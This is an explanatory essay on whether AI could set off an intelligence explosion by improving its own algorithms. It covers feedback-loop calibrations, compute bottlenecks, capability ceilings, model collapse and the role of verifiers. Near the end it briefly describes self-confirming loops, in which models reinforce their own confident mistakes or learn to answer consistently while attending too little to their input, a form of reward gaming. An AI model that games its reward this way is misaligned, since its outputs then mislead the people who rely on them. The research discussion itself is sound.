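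Yudkowsky looked to evolution for evidence about the returns on better thinking. A human brain is roughly four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should have stopped enlarging it if each addition had brought sharply smaller benefits. But brains kept growing for millions of years, and humans went on to develop science and technology. Yudkowsky inferred that the returns had not fallen steeply over that range. In 2008, he had also argued that steady growth would require returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate, so a self-improving AI was much more likely either to stop improving or to improve explosively.

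The evolutionary evidence addresses the value of a better mind, as opposed to another copy of the same one, which Jones's equation leaves out. But the evidence stops at the human level, and natural selection favored survival and reproduction, with research ability as a by-product. Much of what people can do also comes from accumulated culture, as Chollet stressed. The argument is good evidence that returns were once high, but it gives little indication of what they are in a modern AI laboratory.

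A post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, instead calls it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level, it grows only slightly faster than a straight line, even though every improvement helps with the next. The chess comparison is also an analogy, and settling the matter requires measuring how much more research a more capable AI produces.

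### Multiplying round a loop and adding the loops

Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as a separate variable in the feedback loop. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They calculate a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities of its links. If several loops lead from efficiency back to its own rate of improvement, they add the strengths of those loops.

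Suppose that 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and that 1 per cent more capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.8 per cent. This loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. There is also a direct loop, because past discoveries affect how hard the next ones are, and Jones's equation gives it a strength of 1 − β. If β is 0.5, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and progress slows. If capability instead speeds up progress by 1.2 per cent, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates. (The model with AI researchers is a special case. Labour rises in step with efficiency, and progress rises by λ per cent for each 1 per cent of labour, so the total is 1 × λ + 1 − β.)

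For use with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

The product on the left differs from the loop strength, but both pass 1 at the same moment. Buying chips and data with AI revenue would add more loops, which could push the whole system over the threshold even if this one fell short. Simple addition no longer works when several quantities accumulate at once, so the fuller version uses matrix algebra. The calibration leaves out the economic loops, partly because they are slower.

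### The calibration

For the return to research, the economists divide a yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency by a yearly tripling of research effort, which gives 1.

The third factor comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across past models, the ECI score has risen by about 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold increase in training compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The calibration assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, and sets the factor at 6.5.

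For the product to exceed 1, each additional point has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so on these figures Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than that.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff surveyed in the spring of 2026 estimated their productivity gain from AI at about fourfold. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, which makes the product just under 0.6.

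At that value, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points of capability, which raises research effort by 48 per cent. But with a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research effort needed to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. Progress would therefore slow if compute and human staff stopped growing. At 15 per cent a point, 4.5 points would double research effort, just enough to keep that rate steady.

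None of the inputs is secure. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to the calibration | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| AI makes research twice as productive instead of four times | 0.28 |
| Productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4 (last 4 only) | 1.13 |

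The two alternative growth rates for efficiency are published estimates, tenfold from Ho for the whole development process and 2.5-fold from Hans Gundlach and colleagues for pretraining at the largest scale. The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year as a result, the return is lower than 1.

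The productivity figure is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely too high, and it applies to people, who are only part of what research requires. Anthropic says an eightfold rise in the code its engineers produce almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise implies coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

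However, an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The last row of the table has the same 9 per cent average over the whole period, but the latest models are already past the threshold.

The factor of 6.5 is the best measured of the three, but it would be too high if better algorithms help mainly in very large training runs, which would not be possible with fixed compute. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, but they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

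### Naam's case for a weak loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. He expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of other technologies, but calculates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies a factor of about 1.8.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, sums up Naam's reasons. AI can so far automate only short pieces of research, and each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money, and Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion even though they find that AI progress has sped up, because each unit of progress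 has become more expensive, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find.

As with chess ratings, the claim about exponentially rising costs depends heavily on the choice of axes. Each doubling of compute adds the same 4.5 points on the ECI, so returns appear to diminish sharply when points are plotted against compute. But Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI. On that scale, each doubling multiplies capability about 90-fold, and returns appear to increase.

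Their product avoids most of this problem because capability enters it twice, as a result of efficiency and as a cause of research. If each point on the scale became ten, the factor of 6.5 would rise to 65 and the research gained per point would fall to a tenth, leaving the product unchanged. A flattening chart is therefore poor evidence for Naam's conclusion, but the conclusion could still be right. With the other two inputs unchanged, the loop would be 5 to 10 times too weak if AI had made research as a whole only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. That is possible if engineers overrate their own gains and much of the work depends on other things.

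Smith sets against this the argument of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous problems in about three years. Both fields offer answers that a machine can check and many easy gains for a persistent worker who can connect ideas from neighbouring areas. Patel expects algorithmic progress to become radically faster once AI matches the best human researchers. (METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic also attributes most of a recent acceleration there to AI.)

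Naam's estimate describes the current loop, while Patel's prediction concerns the period after AI can do all of the research work. In the calibration, 1 per cent more efficiency currently adds about 0.56 per cent to research effort. Under full automation with L = CA, it would add 1 per cent through extra copies alone, not counting any improvement in their quality. A loop that is too weak to sustain acceleration today could therefore do so once AI takes over the last human tasks, if the return to research is then above 1.

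## Inputs and limits that could stall the loop

Even if AI did all the thinking in AI research, it would still need chips to run experiments. If the supply of chips were fixed, experiments could become a bottleneck, limiting the pace of research even as the other work sped up.

Suppose a ten-week research cycle consists of eight weeks of coding and analysis and two weeks of waiting for test runs to finish. If AI does the coding and analysis ten times as fast, the cycle takes 2.8 weeks and research goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI does them a hundred times as fast, research goes about 4.8 times as fast. Even if coding and analysis took no time at all, the two weeks of waiting would remain, and research would go only 5 times as fast.

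The limit rises steeply as the unchanged part shrinks. If that part took up 4 per cent of the original cycle instead of 20, the limit would be 25 times instead of 5. Chan and colleagues therefore think that tasks AI cannot yet do need not prevent an intelligence explosion if automation advances quickly enough, though they know of no data on which tasks will be automated last.

### Substitutes and complements

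Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it cannot. Researchers and experimental compute could be either. Careful researchers choose better experiments and so need fewer of them, but they still have to run some.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ per cent more compute per worker. Values above 1 indicate substitutes and values below 1 complements. A standard formula for research effort F, with compute K, labour L and a weight γ for compute, is

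F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). The ten-week cycle has σ = 0.5 and a weight of 0.2 on waiting. The table gives the speed of research when labour grows, compute stays fixed and the two have equal weights.

| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
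| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

Doubling the labour gives nearly the same result in every row, so ordinary staffing changes are a poor guide to what would happen in a laboratory with a hundred times as many AI researchers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They collected fewer than 30 yearly observations from DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). They examined how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages.

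Two specifications gave opposite answers. In the compute specification, the inputs are labour and research compute, and σ is 2.58. This makes them strong substitutes: when the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. In the frontier-experiments specification, compute is replaced by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

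The same history can support either answer to whether compute can substitute for researchers. The cost of a single calculation fell, but the largest models grew so much that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, compute took a growing share of research spending. This could mean that companies bought more compute as calculations got cheaper, substituting it for labor, or that they kept paying for increasingly expensive experiments because they could not do without them.

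Whitfill and Wu calculate that, if compute and labour are complements, progress can accelerate without more chips only when each discovery makes later ones so much easier that a human staff of constant size could already set off an explosion. They consider that fairly implausible.

Some results within the analysis are evidence against the compute specification. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to −0.10. When compute prices are calculated another way, the compute specification also gives a σ of 0.89, which is slightly on the complements side of 1 but too close to 1 to tell whether the inputs are complements or substitutes.

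But the frontier-experiments specification depends more heavily on poor data. Whitfill and Wu's only source on research compute was a press report that OpenAI's spending on it in 2024 was a third of its spending on training, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Getting the ratio's size wrong would not harm the estimate if the true ratio stayed constant, but drift could ruin it, and nobody outside the companies seems to know even the present ratio. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine tenths of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and a tenth on final training runs.

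Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They propose an experiment in which AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare the teams' progress. The table suggests that the amounts would have to differ far more than twofold. That would be very expensive with human staff, but AI agents could supply the labour more cheaply. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also argue that experiments are now the best way to make progress on the question. One round of experiments would not be enough, though, because the need for compute may grow as training runs grow.

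### Cheaper and better-chosen experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, replies that experiments are the scarce input and that better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of AI ability. Research effort therefore doubles even if researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

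This works as long as experiments at a given level of ability remain informative. But if a useful experiment always needs 1 per cent of the compute of the largest training run, better algorithms improve the experiment and the full-sized run equally, and a laboratory that could run a hundred such experiments can still run only a hundred. Most of the disagreement about compute is about which of these descriptions is more accurate.

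Forethought's position has some historical support. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the global supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against the strictest view, that progress is impossible without such experiments. It is weaker evidence about a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, because total compute and research staff were both growing quickly throughout. Josephson's 2025 newsletter article *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports contrary research, which found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate.

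AI researchers might also get more from each experiment by designing it better, stopping it early when it is clearly failing, or predicting large-scale results from small-scale ones. If a company could predict accurately from runs a thousandth of the full size, it could run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this does not change the condition for an explosion. It raises the limit on the speed of research, but the limit keeps rising only if AI keeps getting better at predicting from small runs.

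Some sceptics borrow values of σ from other industries. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, for example, would cap AI research at five or six times its present pace. Forethought considers such low caps implausible. The estimates for other industries describe the effect of adding workers, but an automated laboratory would also have faster and more intelligent ones. In one small survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if everyone on a research staff were as good as its best member instead of its median one.

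Forethought's best guess for σ is between 0.83 and 1, which puts the cap at 32 times the present pace or more. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) 100,000-fold in under a year. In a more recent assessment, Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of the model, so this limit did not apply in the 49 per cent of simulations that met both conditions for an explosion.

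### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

A loop can also accelerate without making AI much more useful outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. For the loop to accelerate, only the narrow capabilities have to feed back into research.

Algorithmic efficiency can accelerate while growth in an AI's usefulness for other work slows down. Suppose a laboratory's first four doublings of efficiency take 12, 10, 8 and 6 months, and raise its AI's usefulness in other work by 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent. Efficiency is accelerating, but usefulness grows at yearly rates of about 20, 12, 8 and 5 per cent. In the economists' terms, broad capabilities accelerate only if the loop strength, plus the percentage change in the pass-through from efficiency to usefulness for each 1 per cent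 gain in efficiency, is above 1. A loop strength of 1.2 is therefore not enough if the pass-through falls by 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent gain, because the sum is only 0.9.

Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that progress could accelerate in some skills but not others, because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while a lack of suitable data could hold back other skills. They do not expect a clean division. A narrow acceleration might include much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and could eventually spread to work that is harder to check.

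Progress in algorithms could itself stall if AI improves only some of them. Suppose that building a model takes two processes whose compute costs add up. If A1 and A2 are their efficiencies and A is the efficiency of the whole, then

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose the first process uses 10 units of compute and the second uses 90. AI helps only with the second, repeatedly halving the compute that process needs. The halvings come faster at first because each one makes the AI better at finding the next.

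| Halving | Months it takes | Total cost afterwards | Yearly growth in overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 55.0 | 82% |
| 2nd | 8 | 32.5 | 120% |
| 3rd | 6 | 21.3 | 134% |
| 4th | 5 | 15.6 | 109% |
| 5th | 5 | 12.8 | 61% |
| 6th | 5 | 11.4 | 32% |

For the first 26 months, growth accelerates. But the first process still takes 10 units, so the total can never fall below 10, and overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold. By the sixth halving, the AI is improving too slowly to shorten the wait for the seventh. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Another could begin if AI also started to improve the first process.

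A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its maximum efficiency. Kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip, can only get twice as good if they already achieve 50 per cent of the possible efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands or more and may still be able to improve a lot. The economists expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, where testing takes many. Companies could therefore learn something about how long a spurt will last by recording which kinds of algorithm AI is improving.

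### Ceilings

Even without bottlenecks, ability could approach a limit. The highest limit Ord describes is on what intelligence itself can achieve. A perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game to an opponent with a large enough advantage, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Resources set a lower limit, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion to others would be slow.

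Progress could also stop far below those levels. The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chip. Training data may lack what a system needs to learn some skills. The starting system might also have limitations that stall the process before it reaches any of these ceilings, in which case two intelligence explosions could end at quite different levels.

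Physical limits on computing are less restrictive than they sound. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) calculate how fast a data centre can process information given its power, cooling, memory and connections. One limit they use is Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At that limit, a one-gigawatt data centre at room temperature could erase about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second. If each operation erased a thousand bits, the data centre could do more than 10^26 operations a second, roughly as many as an entire frontier training run in 2025.

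Jafari and colleagues write the limit on improvement as

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ

where I is ability, φ is the rate at which the hardware can process information, and Φ(I) is how much a system of that ability gains from the processing. A power cap limits φ but not Φ. If Φ(I) grows as I², the inequality lets ability reach infinity at a finite date on a constant power supply. Their theorem therefore rules out infinite growth only by adding the same kind of condition as Ord's blow-up condition. A fixed electricity supply does not settle how much a more capable system can achieve with it.

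A high ceiling also has little effect until growth gets close to it. In the standard equation for an S-shaped curve, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M), ability A levels off at M. If M is a million times today's ability, the percentage growth rate is still 99.9 per cent of today's when ability has grown 1,000-fold, and 90 per cent when it has grown 100,000-fold. Such a ceiling rules out infinite growth but leaves room for a rise that would transform the world.

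### A loop that accelerates for a while

Burtsev built a model of what happens as research approaches the limit of a particular approach, such as today's neural networks. Ability x runs on a logarithmic scale from 0 today to 1 at the limit, and the productivity of direct research falls as (1 − x)². Halfway to the limit, research is a quarter as productive as it is today. Burtsev's ratio of feedback to growing difficulty is then

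ratio = aχ(1 − x)/2

where a is the strength of the feedback if nothing goes to waste, and χ is the share of it that survives testing and reaches the next system. Burtsev has χ rise from a half towards 1 as AI improves. At first this can raise the ratio, but near the limit the factor 1 − x always pulls it back below 1.

With a = 3, the ratio starts at 0.75, rises above 1 when x reaches about 0.11, peaks at 1.06 and drops below 1 again when x reaches about 0.3. The loop amplifies improvements only between those two values of x. Burtsev then calculates when broad competence (x = 0.5) and superintelligence (x = 0.8) arrive.

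| Feedback | Years to broad competence | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| a = 0.5 (ratio never reaches 1) | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| a = 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| a = 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| a = 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The dates are not forecasts. Burtsev set the timescale so that broad competence would arrive in 2050 without feedback, in line with surveys of experts, and chose the values of a to illustrate different kinds of behaviour. The differences between rows are more informative than the dates. With a = 3, the loop falls back below the threshold well before broad competence, but broad competence still arrives 11 years early because the progress already made remains after amplification ends. With a = 15, both milestones arrive before the ratio drops below 1.

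The limit in this model applies to one approach to AI, so a breakthrough that raised it might start another burst of acceleration. AI could then advance in several bursts with slower periods between them.

Burtsev treats a shortage of chips separately, as a delay in putting new software to use. Suppose superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as broad competence, and the available compute grows by about 28 per cent a year. If developers reach broad competence with twice the compute it requires, they must wait about 16 years for the remaining 50-fold increase. With a = 3, the software would be ready four years before the chips.

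## How a system can gain information it did not already have

More chips would not help a system that had run out of things to learn, so continued growth depends on whether a system can learn from its own output alone. In the 1940s John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, considered a similar question about machines that build machines. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his answer: below a critical size, each machine builds a simpler one, but above it the process can become "explosive", with each machine building a more complex one. Von Neumann was considering the complexity of designs. Information theory sets a stricter limit on gaining knowledge about the world, though people easily overstate it.

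### The data processing inequality

Suppose a witness sees a coin toss and reports the result correctly nine times in ten. Information theory measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another, and one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The witness's report carries 0.53 bits about the toss. If an equally unreliable friend passes the report on, the second-hand version is right 82 per cent of the time and carries 0.32 bits. A more careful friend could preserve all 0.53 bits, but nobody who has only the report can raise that figure by rewording it, copying it or thinking about it for longer.

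In general, let X be the source, Y a message about it, and Z anything that somebody makes from Y without looking at X again. The data processing inequality is

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other. In words, processing a message cannot add information about its source.

An AI model that learns only from another model's output cannot hold more information about the world than the first model did. If the first model's training data fit two theories of a disease equally well, no amount of text it generates will show which theory is right.

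### Answers that the data already imply

The inequality treats everything that Y implies as already known, however much computation it takes to work out. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, so anyone who has the product counts as knowing the factors, even though finding them can take years.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learnt chess by playing against itself. It started with the rules and no human games, and ended with superhuman play and megabytes of learnt weights. The rules already determined the best move in every position, but nobody could use that information until a computer had done some of the computation needed to extract it.

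Epiplexity is a proposed measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, excluding noise it cannot predict. One experiment used rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A fixed rule updated every cell 48 times, based only on the cell and its two neighbours, and language models had to predict the last row from the first. Under one rule, the models soon predicted almost everything. Under another, they made no progress because the result looked random to them. Under a third, they kept improving throughout training. The programs that produced the three datasets were nearly identical and did the same amount of computing. Computation can therefore create something worth learning, but the same amount of it can just as easily produce trivial or useless output.

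### Models trained on their own output

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on a loop of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model was then given each passage of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and generated the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The researchers fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and continued for nine generations. They scored each model on real articles by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

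Fine-tuning on real articles had cut the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations trained only on generated text had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in every round, the loss was minor. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

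Much of the damage comes from sampling. If a word appears in one sentence in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A model that copied the sample exactly would never use the word, and no later model could recover it. Rare things disappear first, and if the process continued for ever, only one output would survive. Shumailov and colleagues call this degeneration model collapse. (Real models also add mistakes of their own, and later generations wrote passages that the original model would never have produced.)

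*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examined whether keeping the old data stops models from getting worse when they train on other models' output. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories, then had each model write a new set of stories for the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on test stories rose with each generation. When the researchers added the new stories to the old, the error stayed level or fell. They also tried replacing the old stories while making each artificial dataset as large as the accumulated one. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the originals mattered as well as having more data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tests drift from a starting dataset rather than any special quality of human writing.

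A simplified linear model shows why accumulating data helps. Suppose the first model's error is 1. If new data replace old, each generation adds another 1, and the error after 100 generations is 100. If the data are all artificial but the dataset keeps growing, the nth generation adds about 1/n, so the error is about 5.2 after 100 generations and grows without limit. If the developer keeps all the data, the nth generation adds at most about 1/n², and the total never exceeds 1.65. Accumulation worked less well in image models than in the linear model. Their error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the faces they generated.

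A model's error can stay limited without the model improving. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating artificial data leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites earlier evidence that regularly adding new real data prevents collapse.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) sounds more pessimistic, stating that even a small proportion of artificial data can induce collapse. The disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that keeps growing, whereas in work that Zhang and colleagues describe, it means that larger datasets stop helping. A model could have the second problem without the first. *SynthSentry* (2026) lists studies that found degradation in image and code models too.

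A system can learn from its own output if a reliable check picks out the good parts. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), experiments have found that models trained on artificial data that passed a check can perform much better than those trained on unchecked data, and sometimes better than those trained on the full set of human-written data.

### Verifiers

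A verifier is a test of whether an output is correct that does not rely on the system's own judgement. Suppose a model solves a hard kind of problem once in 100 attempts. A successor that imitated all the attempts would still succeed about once in 100. A successor trained only on the attempts that a verifier identifies as correct can do much better. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the verifier's verdicts add information from outside the first model.

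Games come with a verifier, since the rules determine who won. They also let a system practise against itself, so it always has an opponent of about its own strength. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes versions of self-play for reasoning in which one copy of a model sets problems at the edge of what another copy can solve. These work very well where a program can check the answers.

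The survey by Chen and colleagues ranks the available checks from strongest to weakest. Proof checkers rank highest because they do not accept a false step. Tests that run a program are reliable but incomplete, since a faulty program can pass them all. Trained AI judges are limited by their own competence, and a model's confidence in its own answers is the weakest check. The survey finds that systems with stronger checks have shown stronger self-improvement, though it presents this as a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. A sound verifier does not guarantee lasting improvement. In one coding study the survey covers, the success rate rose during training and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward was verifiable.

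One example of a verifier at work is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No mathematician could have read that much in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

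The proof needed no new observation of the world. The axioms of mathematics already implied the hypothesis, but nobody had known that they did. Without the checker, 17 million lines of plausible argument would have been of little use, because one wrong step could have invalidated them.

People still supplied important parts. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes an earlier project that produced a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Lean's shared library. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended or that it was worth proving.

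A finished proof becomes feedback only when later work uses it. The Lean website describes Tau Ceti, a project in which people plan the direction, AI systems write and review proofs, Lean checks them, and the results go into a reusable library. Mathematicians have also started to wait for their proofs to be checked before they publish. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that Tristan Buckmaster released three results on fluid flow with Lean-verified proofs in September but held back another because its verification had not finished.

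### Experiments and users

In some fields, each answer needs a six-month experiment, such as a test of whether a treatment slows a disease. Suppose the existing data leave 1,024 explanations equally likely. A yes-or-no experiment yields at most one bit of information, so the system needs at least ten experiments to identify the right explanation. Ten experiments take five years if the design of each depends on the result of the last, however fast the system thinks, but only six months if the system can plan them all in advance and run them together. If each result has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the system needs at least 19 experiments. By comparison, a proof checker that took one second per answer would give nearly 16 million answers in six months.

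Simulation can replace some experiments. Finzi and colleagues argue that if a large enough computer could precisely simulate the processes behind natural data, simulated data could in principle replace natural data. But this requires the right equations and enough computing power, and a simulation with the wrong equations will not reveal the mistake. In robotics, Chen and colleagues find that checking is still expensive, noisy and slow.

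Users are another source of outside information. When a programmer reports that a suggested fix did not work, the developer learns something that the model's weights did not contain. Shumailov and colleagues expect data about genuine human interactions to become more valuable as AI-generated text fills the web. User data could also create a feedback loop, because a better system attracts more users, who supply more data.

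The benefit of having more users depends on what the developer is trying to learn. A fault that occurs once in a million uses will probably not appear in 1,000 uses, but it will appear about ten times in ten million. For anything common, the benefit of adding users shrinks quickly, since quadrupling their number only halves the random error in an estimate. User feedback can also be misleading, because users can prefer a persuasive answer to a correct one.

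*What Improves, Who Drives It* lists people, the environment and AI judges as sources of feedback. An AI judge that consults no other source can contribute only what it learnt in training or can work out, so it does not replace feedback from people or the environment.

### Zenil's argument against unlimited self-training

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, turns the problem of feeding on one's own output into a general argument against an intelligence explosion. Let P be the pattern of real-world data, Qₜ the pattern that model t produces, and αₜ the share of fresh outside data in the next round of training. The next model then learns from the mixture

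αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

If αₜ is zero and the copying is perfect, the next model is identical to the last. If the samples are finite, variety shrinks, as it did in the collapse experiments. Small errors also accumulate because there is no outside data to correct the model towards P, and its average output drifts at random. Zenil takes real autonomy to mean that αₜ falls towards zero, and concludes that such a system degenerates instead of growing explosively.

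A model can still keep getting closer to the world when the share of outside data shrinks each round. If the copying is perfect, each round closes a fraction of the remaining gap equal to that round's share of outside data. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1 per cent of the original gap is left after 99 rounds, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half the original gap always remains. The gap shrinks to zero only if the shares add up to an infinite total, and Zenil accepts in the revised paper that a shrinking share can suffice on this condition. In practice each round also adds new errors, which have to shrink too.

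The argument also assumes that each model imitates the last, mistakes included. Zenil counts self-play, proof checkers and experiments as outside signals, but originally held that a verifier avoids the problem only if it is perfect. That requirement seems too strict. Suppose a model is right 20 per cent of the time, and a test passes 90 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 69 per cent of the answers that pass are right. If the next model reproduces those answers and the test makes its mistakes at random, another round of testing raises the figure to 95 per cent. But if the test always makes the same mistakes, everything that passed once passes again, and the figure stays at 69 per cent.

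A narrower claim still holds: a system with no verifier and a rapidly vanishing supply of new data cannot keep learning about the world. Chen and colleagues reach a similar view, but add that no practical system has to operate this way and that nobody has established how little outside information a system needs to keep learning.

### Loops that confirm their own mistakes

A test that keeps passing the same wrong answers is a simple case of what Chen and colleagues call a self-confirming loop. The danger is greatest when the same model produces and judges the answers, because it tends to miss its own errors. In one study they describe, rewards tied to the model's confidence reinforced the mistakes it was most confident about. In another, models that handled images learnt to give consistent answers while attending too little to the image.

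Loss of diversity is another typical failure. A model that sets problems for its partner can settle on a narrow range of problems that earn a reward, leaving the partner with nothing new to learn. Long conversations between models can also drift into the same few patterns, whatever the starting topic.

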